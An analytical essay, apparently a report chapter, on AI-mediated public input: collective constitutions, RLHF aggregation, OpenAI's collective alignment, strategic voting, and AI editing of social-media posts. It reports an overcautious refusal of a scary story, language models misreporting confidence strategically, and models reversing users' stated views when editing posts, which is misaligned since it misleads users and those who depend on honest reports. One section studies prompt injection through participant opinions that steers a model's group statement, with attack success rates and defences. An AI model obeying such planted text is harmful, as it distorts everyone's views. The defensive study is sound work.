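The researchers had also written 21 seed statements. They thought these were unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of these nine were among the seven seeds based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants might have proposed the same rules unprompted, since most people would support a rule such as not endorsing torture. Still, the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it would have been without these seeds.

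### Choosing and rewording the principles

Participants' votes determined the order of the statements, and the researchers decided how many to keep. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution and used that number as the cutoff, taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did this to make the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail.

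The resulting threshold was a consensus score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, and the score multiplies the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% in each. If everyone in one group agreed, the statement still needed 72% of the other. According to the paper's figure, the groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the 1,002 reported participants. If those sizes are correct, a statement could have the support of the whole larger group and 70% of the smaller one, or 89% of all members, and still miss the threshold.

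The threshold for adopting a principle was much stricter than a simple majority, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is wrong to object that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. The smaller group's power was still limited, as the objection suggests. It could block a rule it disliked, but a rule that 95% of its members wanted would still need the support of 76% of the larger group. Sympathy from other participants can help a minority. For example, the final constitution includes a principle on being accessible to people with disabilities, which has no close match in Anthropic's.

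Seeking consensus also removed most of the difficult questions. The team had tagged eight seed statements as potentially controversial, and only the one on conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final text. Consensus also failed on two opposing statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting personal liberty before collective welfare. The constitution therefore gives the model no guidance on that conflict, and how the model handles it depends on the rest of its training.

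The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded a sign of which ideas mattered most to people. The final 75 principles have equal weight, so "Choose the response that is least scary" counts as much as the principle against encouraging users to hurt themselves or others.

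### How the public's model behaved

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one, keeping everything else the same. Human raters also chatted with the models and picked the responses they preferred. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a higher score means more wins.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
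| Language and knowledge questions (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on all four measures, although the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the public model was at most slightly worse. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text consistently refers to harmlessness.

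The public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. The team thinks this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, and people may want a chatbot's answers about politics to be quite different from their own views.

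Some rules seem to have had effects that their supporters might not have wanted. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly said it did not learn from new experiences. The researchers connect the public model's answer to a public principle about learning from mistakes, but the answer conflicts with several other principles about telling the truth. The team chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often such problems arise.

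Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any specific principle. Participants influenced the text of the constitution, and probably the model's general behaviour, but nobody can say how much any particular rule changed that behaviour.

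### Ordinary preference training is also a vote

Anthropic also trained both models on the same human feedback about helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The reward model usually uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the Habermas Machine's reward model. Unlike the Habermas Machine's, it has no information about the person choosing, so it has to give each response one score for everybody.

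Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when hidden context affects people's choices, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the responses that developers compare it with.

Fitting the model adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted win rate matches its average observed win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any other response, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

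The earlier group of five, in which three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, shows what this can do:

| Option | People who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Borda points | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

The scores set C at zero and leave out the small correction. They imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A. B gets the higher score because everyone prefers it to C, and a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to give response B. The Schulze method picks A from the same rankings.

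If the developer leaves out C, A wins by 3 to 2. Nobody has changed their mind and C had no chance of winning, but including C changes whether A or B wins. Whoever chooses which responses to compare can therefore choose the winner. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the developer kept C but asked about B and C less than a third as often as about each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score.

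The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models learn from limited samples and generalise between similar texts, so their scores should only approximate the Borda count. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely matched it.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much a choice matters to someone. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a college-advice chatbot learns from customers mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may never find out how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons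 alone, however many it collects. To protect the poorer students, a developer would need to ask people how much they care or record something about their circumstances. But asking how much people care could favour those with extreme preferences, and even the Borda count can reward people who misreport their rankings.

As a partial remedy, the team trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the team trained it on one kind of judgement, but 53% when they trained it on both. A developer could use such a drop to find subjects on which raters disagree or apply different standards, but someone would still have to decide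 whose standard to use.

A similar problem probably arises when a model is trained on a constitution. If the reward model's training data doesn't include which principle guided each comparison, differences between principles have the same effect as differences between people's preferences. The resulting model balances truthfulness against friendliness in a way that no participant voted on.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

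OpenAI asked people to judge example responses rather than propose rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and required them all to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses, including three per prompt meant to represent different views of the best answer.

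Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than the content of the Spec.

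Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to draft changes based on these disagreements. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording, and tested whether it made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt.

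OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, gives some of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured or OpenAI proposed | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer wording that allows it whatever the topic, including a specific politician or party | Adopted |
| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
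| Erotica for consenting adults | Allow it | Deferred for more research and product work |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule that allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new wording explains that "general" refers to the audience, not the subject. On erotica, participants agreed with a position that OpenAI already held in principle. OpenAI did not adopt the one listed request that would have changed a principle, which concerned tailored political content. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

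Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published more of the data in *CoVal* (January 2026), with a way to score responses using it. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10, for those they most wanted a response to avoid, to 10, for those they most wanted it to meet. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After removing unusable entries, the OpenAI team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

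The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should give relevant Islamic context, and another is that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these. The team says the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

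In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 5, its weight is 10. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight. This formula helps unusual concerns affect the score, but also gives far more influence to people who write their own criteria.

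The team tested the scores on new responses to 140 prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's overall ranking, with about 75% of pairs in the right order. The researchers produced that ranking by averaging each response's position across participants, which is another Borda count. Each participant ranked only three responses per prompt, so leaving one out could have reversed the crowd's order for the other two.

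### Why the companies keep the final say

OpenAI's main reason for not automatically adopting popular proposals is that participants judged one conversation at a time. A persuasive message tailored to one voter may look harmless, but millions of such messages could distort an election. People who ranked erotic responses weren't asked to weigh them against the safety of children. The company adds that a model may not reliably infer a user's intent, and that some proposals conflict with its safety policy or practical limits.

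These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as binding votes, but weaker reasons to leave the decision entirely to OpenAI, because it designed the study that left the risks out. It could have explained the danger of mass political targeting to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their views.

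LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, points out that OpenAI kept final authority, not the people it surveyed. If the company both decides and reports its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it rejected a change for safety or commercial reasons. Publishing the data helps because other researchers can look for popular requests that never became proposals. An independent panel could also review rejected changes, without having the power to force an unsafe one.

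Huang and colleagues defend their process partly by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they disagree with if a fair procedure produced them. They say all participants were equally able to express views and vote. That was true, but the researchers had far more influence than any participant through the filter, the seeds, the moderation and the threshold. They acknowledge that many of these choices were subjective, and they published their data and code for others to examine. They also warn against treating the method as a substitute for public input into how AI companies are organised and governed.

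### When to ask again

A constitution based on votes from 2023 may not reflect what the same people want now. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that OpenAI revises as models gain capabilities and as it learns from the public. But a company can revise its rules without consulting people again.

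New capabilities are a reason to consult the public again even if nobody's values have changed. Adding option C to the earlier example reversed the order of A and B. In the same way, people who prefer a cautious answer to a detailed one might choose differently once a model can also ask follow-up questions or search for evidence. Another good time to consult people is when they can see a rule's effects. The participants who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary had seen no examples of its behaviour, and some might change their vote after it refused to write a ghost story. A company should also consult again when its product reaches people whom the first sample left out, such as those who failed Anthropic's screening questions.

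To measure whether opinions have changed, a company would have to ask some questions again in exactly the same form, both to earlier participants and to a new sample. The returning participants' answers would show how individuals had changed, and the new sample's would show whether the first group was unusual. OpenAI's follow-up study included both groups but asked them to rank mostly new responses, so it doesn't allow this comparison. Even a well-designed repeat wouldn't show whether people had changed their minds on their own or through using the chatbot.

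Choosing when to consult the public is also a form of agenda power. A company could wait until public opinion suits it, or repeat the consultation until it gets the answer it wants. It could avoid this suspicion by announcing in advance a fixed schedule and the events that would trigger an earlier round. But if rounds were very frequent, the rules would keep changing for users and developers, and small random differences between samples could look like changes in public opinion.

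## Participants who misstate their views or plant instructions to steer the result

A participant can steer an AI-mediated process dishonestly by reporting a false preference, as the fifth person in the earlier example did by giving draft A a zero. The false preference still counts as one person's view, so its effect depends on the aggregation rule. A participant can also write text that the language model treats as an instruction, and this can change how the model handles everyone's views, whatever the rule.

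### Why most voting rules reward some false reports

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other participants report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Every such rule either rewards misreporting in some situations or has a dictator, one person whose favourite always wins. The handbook chapter *Barriers to manipulation in voting* uses "manipulation" simply as a technical term for this kind of misreporting, though it also gives reasons why the practice can be undesirable.

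The theorem applies to the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose group statements. In the earlier example of nine people whose majorities formed a cycle, suppose four rank the options A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Option A wins. If the last two both falsely put C first, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them does this, A and C tie.

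To find this move, the two would need a good idea of how the other seven would vote. The theorem proves that such opportunities exist, but not that they are common or that people would notice them. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a dishonest participant would also have to guess how a false opinion would affect the reward model's output.

When only two options can win, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. The Habermas Machine ends with a choice between two options, the first winning statement and the revised one. But participants' earlier opinions, rankings and critiques determine which two statements reach that step, so participants could still misstate their views earlier to steer the result.

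Misstating one's views can do more harm in deliberation than in a secret ballot because other people may change their minds in response. An exaggerated objection might win a concession in the group statement and then persuade readers who think the objection is sincere. Misstatements are also hard to detect, since someone who states a different view in the next round may have lied earlier or may have learned something.

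### When the median makes honesty safe

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but some questions limit which rankings make sense. When a council sets a budget, for example, most residents have an ideal amount and like other amounts less the further those are above or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that choosing the median of people's ideal amounts is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

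Suppose five people want budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. If they all answer truthfully, the mean is 40 and the median is 30. If the group uses the mean, the person who wants 100 can get it by saying 400. If the group uses the median, the result stays at 30 for any figure that person gives above 30, and a figure below 30 would move the result further from what they want.

Moulin also described every other rule that is strategyproof in this setting, treats everyone alike, and never picks an amount when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. Each of these rules takes the median of the real ballots and some fixed ones, which always number fewer than the voters. Adding two ballots of zero to the five budgets, for example, lowers the result from 30 to 20. Nobody gains by lying under these rules, but whoever sets the fixed ballots has considerable power over the result, which can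 leave voters with little influence.

### Why written opinions have no simple median

The possible sizes of a budget lie on a line, but written opinions differ in many ways at once. Moulin noted that the idea of a single peak does not carry over directly to two dimensions. Taking a separate median for each part of a decision can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose one resident wants to spend an entire budget of 90 on buses, another wants to spend it all on parks, and a third wants to spend it all on libraries. The proposed amounts for each service are 90, 0 and 0, so every median is zero and the council spends nothing.

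Software can turn opinions into coordinates, as the Habermas Machine's researchers did for their analysis, and look for a middle point. If that point is the average, one person can move it anywhere by reporting an extreme enough opinion. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports, is more robust because each person pulls it towards their own report with the same force, however far away the report is.

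El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, explain that no minority of voters, even working together, can move the geometric median wherever they like. But a single voter can still gain by lying. In a simple case with three voters, an honest voter gets a result about 15% further from their ideal point than if they had told the best lie. The researchers also prove that the possible gain has no upper limit across all cases, although the largest gains occur only when the voter's ideal point is in a very precise place. When there are many voters with independent views, the gain has a limit that depends on how opinions are distributed.

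People who misstate their views tend to gain the most by shifting their reports towards the dimension on which the group is already most divided. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if everyone did this, voters would end up ignoring everything except that division. In a transport consultation, people might stop mentioning bus fares and only restate their side in the dispute over cyclists.

Even with a fair middle point, a model would still have to write a statement for it, and the proofs cover only the point's coordinates, not the statement's wording.

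### Strategic raters in preference training

The same problem affects the training of chatbots on human preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to make the finished chatbot suit them. One of their examples has two raters and two responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about caution. Response A offers half a unit of each, while response B offers three-quarters of a unit of detail and no caution.

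| First rater's report | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| Pretends to dislike caution | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |

The first rater gains a quarter of a unit by lying, and the second loses half a unit as a result. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can claim to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody and so reduce the average benefit almost to zero under an existing training method.

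Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof treats training as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two responses. Following one rater fails when all the others disagree with that rater, and choosing between two fixed responses fails when both are nearly worthless. This limit describes the worst case, and a method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

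They then propose a method that avoids this limit by adding assumptions. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a response, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each chatbot by its worst result across all the plausible medians and picks the one with the best score. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the upper bound on that gain halves when each rater judges four times as many pairs.

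Adding raters brings the median closer to the average, but it also multiplies the effect of estimation errors. If the number of raters doubled, each would have to judge about four times as many pairs to keep the effect of these errors from growing. The guarantees also require each rater's preferences to be a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot to be able to vary each feature independently. Independent variation is doubtful for text, since a chatbot can rarely add detail without adding length.

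Language models can also misreport when doing so could benefit them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models reported confidence about 0.22 higher when their reports determined which agents the system selected.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives participants' opinions and the organiser's instructions as text, and it may not distinguish between them. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone deliberately exploits this weakness. An organiser can't prevent it by restricting access, because the system has to accept text from participants.

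*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), tests how far such text can move a group statement. The relevant chapter was written with three co-authors and was still under review for the FAccT 2027 conference. It uses opinions from the 2023 Habermas Machine experiments, limited to 301 questions that people could answer with yes, no or not sure.

The researchers tested attacks on 62 of these questions. Seven fairly small language models wrote statements from each group's original opinions, then from altered sets in which planted text had replaced one opinion. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority, which left about 35,500 pairs of statements. They measured the misalignment rate, which is the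 share of these pairs in which the planted text changed the label.

Groups whose original result was ambiguous were the most exposed. These were groups that had split evenly or in which most people were unsure.

| Original result | Planted text favoured the proposal | Planted text opposed the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% changed to agreement | 49.2% changed to disagreement |
| Clearly on the other side | 58% changed to agreement | 35.3% changed to disagreement |

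All seven models had higher misalignment rates in ambiguous cases. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that little constrains a model's statement when there is no clear majority. But the change in the vote count may explain part of the difference. If planted support replaces one opponent's opinion in a group split two to two, the count becomes three to one, even if the model treats the planted text as an ordinary opinion. A fairer comparison would replace that opponent's opinion with a sincere opinion supporting the same side as the planted text. A one-vote shift can't explain the changes in groups with large majorities.

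In nearly every model, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties worked more often than those favouring the positions of left-wing pro-independence parties. The team matched the questions to the parties' 2024 manifestos, and the parties took no part in the attacks or the original discussions. If this pattern holds elsewhere, equally determined attackers could have unequal influence depending on their politics.

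### How far the defences helped

The team tested three defences on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, adding them one at a time:

| Defences in use | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious contributions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus a short structured summary in place of each opinion | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

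The detector caught over 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, but the rate fell by only about ten points. Many of the remaining errors therefore probably came from the model's poor handling of the opinions that were left. This explanation fits the large improvement from the final step, which trained the model to list everyone's position and work out the majority before writing a statement. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the count reduced the rate to 29.6%, while two defences from the security literature left it at 46% to 47%.

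With no attack, the full set of defences changed the direction of about 15% of statements compared with the undefended model. The structured summaries can also lose nuance or introduce reasons nobody gave, which would add to the problems minority opinions already face in summaries. Training the model to follow the majority may suit a poll better than a mediator. If a group split three to two and the model wrote a balanced compromise, this test would count the compromise as an error.

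The figures also depend on the attacks used. All were readable by people, and the detector only had to recognise fairly simple ones. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that evade it, so a high detection rate today doesn't guarantee protection later.

### Safeguards

The geometric median resists manipulation by any minority of voters, but one person who can open enough accounts can become the majority. Identity checks make this harder. They don't prevent real people from coordinating, as raters can on Community Notes, and they do little against planted instructions, since the attacks described above needed only one contribution per group. Checks may also discourage people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee criticising a council service. To protect their anonymity, an independent body could verify participants and give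 the organiser only a single-use code for each.

Organisers can limit the effect of any one contribution by capping its length, using a rule based on medians for numerical questions, or having software record each person's position separately before combining them. Gudiño-Rosero also suggests writing statements for small local groups first and combining them in stages. This could confine an attack to one group, but only if the planted instruction doesn't survive into the text passed to the next stage. Staging can also let a minority of participants win if they are in the right groups, as described earlier.

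Any such limit also restricts honest people. A resident who is the only one to report a danger should have a large effect on the result. It makes sense to limit how much one person can change the count of opinions, but not how much attention officials give to a new fact.

**Regenerating the statement without each contribution** applies the removal test for influence. The system rewrites the statement once for each participant, leaving out that person's contribution, and flags any contribution whose absence changes the text a great deal. The operation is simple, and Bakker and colleagues left out opinions in this way, but they were not looking for attacks. There is no direct evidence on how many attacks this check would catch.

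Language models can write different statements from the same opinions, so the organiser must first measure this ordinary variation. If the model writes ten statements for each set of opinions, the check needs 60 statements for five participants and 10,010 for 1,000. Most of those 10,010 would be based on nearly a thousand opinions each, so a large consultation would have to test a sample or check small groups.

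A flagged contribution may be sincere. In an evenly split group, removing almost anyone may change the result, and under the highest-minimum rule a sincere dissenter can decide it alone. A person should read flagged contributions before anyone deletes them, and their authors should be able to reply. The check can also miss attackers who submit two similar texts, because removing one leaves the other in place.

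A vote on the final text lets participants reject a statement that has clearly gone wrong. It also helps against planted text that no detector recognises, because people can judge the result without knowing how the attack worked. The attack study tested only the writing of a statement, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election, critiques or human votes, so its rates don't show how often an attack would succeed against the whole system.

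Participants may still miss a subtle change. When opinions are private, each participant can check whether the statement reflects their own view, but not whether it reflects the group's. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* identifies a recurring criticism of AI mediation, that endorsement is not enough and participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Publishing the opinions without names, alongside the statement, would let people check the statement against the group's views.

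Choosing among drafts offers little protection if they all come from the same contaminated set of opinions. Participants should also be able to reject every draft, with a fallback announced in advance, such as publishing the separate opinions without a group statement. A majority vote between the statement and that fallback would give nobody a reason to vote against their true preference. If rejection led to another draft instead, people could vote down an acceptable text in the hope of getting a better one.

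## AI that edits and explains posts on social networks

An AI system can also shift opinion where nobody has organised a consultation and no participant is cheating. Some social networks have let users ask a language model to improve a post before publishing it, or to explain someone else's post. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. X has a tool for explaining them, called "Explain this post", which runs on its chatbot Grok. These tools handle one message at a time and don't write a group statement. But if one model makes similar small changes to millions of messages, it may alter what people think others believe, and eventually what they believe themselves.

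Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how language models change posts, calculated how those changes could spread through a network, and tested whether a platform's instructions can determine the direction of the changes. According to the team's summary for the public, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), two workshops at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

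### How editing changes a post's position

The experiment used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. For eight topics, the models drafted a post from a one-sentence argument that someone had published online. For six, they improved a real Twitter post. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in total. The instructions were to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

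The researchers measured each post's position with five programs, similar to the one in the Habermas Machine study, that turn text into coordinates representing its meaning. With each program, they compared the post's coordinates with the average coordinates of human-written texts for and against the topic. The combined score runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the post's score after the edit minus its score before.

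In one example, a Twitter user wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made the writer ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. A Llama model turned this into a proud declaration of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. Stronger wording like this would create no overall bias if it raised supporters' scores as much as it lowered opponents' scores. The average change would then be zero, because the researchers used equal numbers of posts for and against each topic.

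On average, Gemma 3 12B, the model examined most closely, moved Twitter posts in favour of five of the six topics and against atheism. Most other models showed similar patterns, although the bias was too small to be statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

The five favoured topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the pattern is not simply left-wing. Part of the pattern may come from a preference for positive wording. Many posts classed as against atheism expressed Christian faith, and making them more enthusiastic would move them further from atheism. But a preference for positive wording would not explain why the models tended to move arguments about the death penalty towards opposing it.

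The main analysis left out posts that crossed from one side to the other, because few users would knowingly publish the opposite of what they meant. These reversals were common for some models, and mostly went in one direction:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
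| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, and its reversals on atheism were mostly in the opposite direction. The choice of model therefore matters more here than for the consultation summaries, where all 18 models neglected unusual opinions to a similar degree.

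Some reversals happened because a model missed sarcasm. One user mocked the UN for finding it alarming that ice cracks in summer, and tagged the post "climate hoax". Ministral rewrote it as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice. An author would probably notice such a reversal, but might accept a slightly stronger or weaker version of their own view. The smaller shifts may therefore matter more, even though each has less effect.

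Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write a statement on each topic. Models that supported a position tended to move other people's posts towards it, but the correlation was only 0.41, so their stated opinions explain about 17% of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to shift posts against it. A company that tested only its chatbot's stated opinions could miss a bias in how the chatbot edits.

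The scores are estimates. The combined programs classified 87% of the human-written Twitter posts correctly, but only 82% of those on feminism, so some apparent reversals could be errors. To test the scores, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views to varying degrees before it edited posts. The scores moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. This is good evidence that the scores capture real differences in position. It also shows that an operator could easily change the bias with a sentence that users never see.

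### How a small bias can spread

To calculate the effect on a whole network, the researchers adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In Friedkin–Johnsen opinion dynamics, people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people around them, but never completely let go of the opinion they started with. Other researchers have tested the model in experiments with people and on real-world data. With the AI added, the opinion of person i in the next round is:

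xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(0) is the person's starting opinion, between 0 and 1, and xⱼ(t) is the opinion of another person, j, in round t. λᵢ is the person's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person j, and the sum runs over everyone they pay attention to. The function f is the AI transformation, which turns the opinion person j holds into the one that others see. Without the AI, f(x) = x, so someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 who starts at 0.2 and hears an average of 0.6 would move to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

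For the mathematical analysis, the team used a simple transformation:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The symbol ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one position it leaves unchanged. The share of the original opinion that remains after editing is m. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, others see a post at 0.4 as 0.46 and a post at 0.9 as 0.86. The AI therefore makes opponents sound more favourable and the strongest supporters less so.

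The average opinion is easy to calculate if everyone has the same stubbornness λ and the network is doubly stochastic. This means that the attention each person gives adds up to 1, and so does the attention each person receives. A network of friends who influence each other equally has this property. Nobody's opinion then counts for more than anyone else's, so the average of what people hear equals the average of what people post. If a₀ is the average starting opinion and a is the average once it stops changing, then:

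a = λa₀ + (1 − λ)[ma + (1 − m)ν]

Moving the terms with a to one side and subtracting a₀ gives the shift:

a − a₀ = [(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))] × (1 − m)(ν − a₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − a₀), is the one-off bias, which is how far the AI would move the average post if it edited everyone's starting opinion once. The network multiplies this bias by the fraction in square brackets.

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and the average starting opinion is 0.4. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44 = 1.59, so the average rises by about 0.095 and settles near 0.495. A population that leaned clearly against the proposal ends up almost evenly balanced. Most of the rise happens in the first two rounds, with the average reaching 0.442 after one round, 0.466 after two and 0.479 after three.

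The bias grows because people pass it on. In the first round, a reader sees posts that the AI has made slightly more favourable and becomes slightly more favourable too. That reader's next post starts from the new opinion, and the AI moves it again. Stubbornness limits the process by pulling everyone back towards where they began:

| Stubbornness λ | Multiplier | Final average opinion | Weight of the AI's neutral point in that average |
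|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.593 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.495 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.450 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 8% |

The multiplier exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If m is 0.8, stubbornness must be below about 0.44. Above that level, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias.

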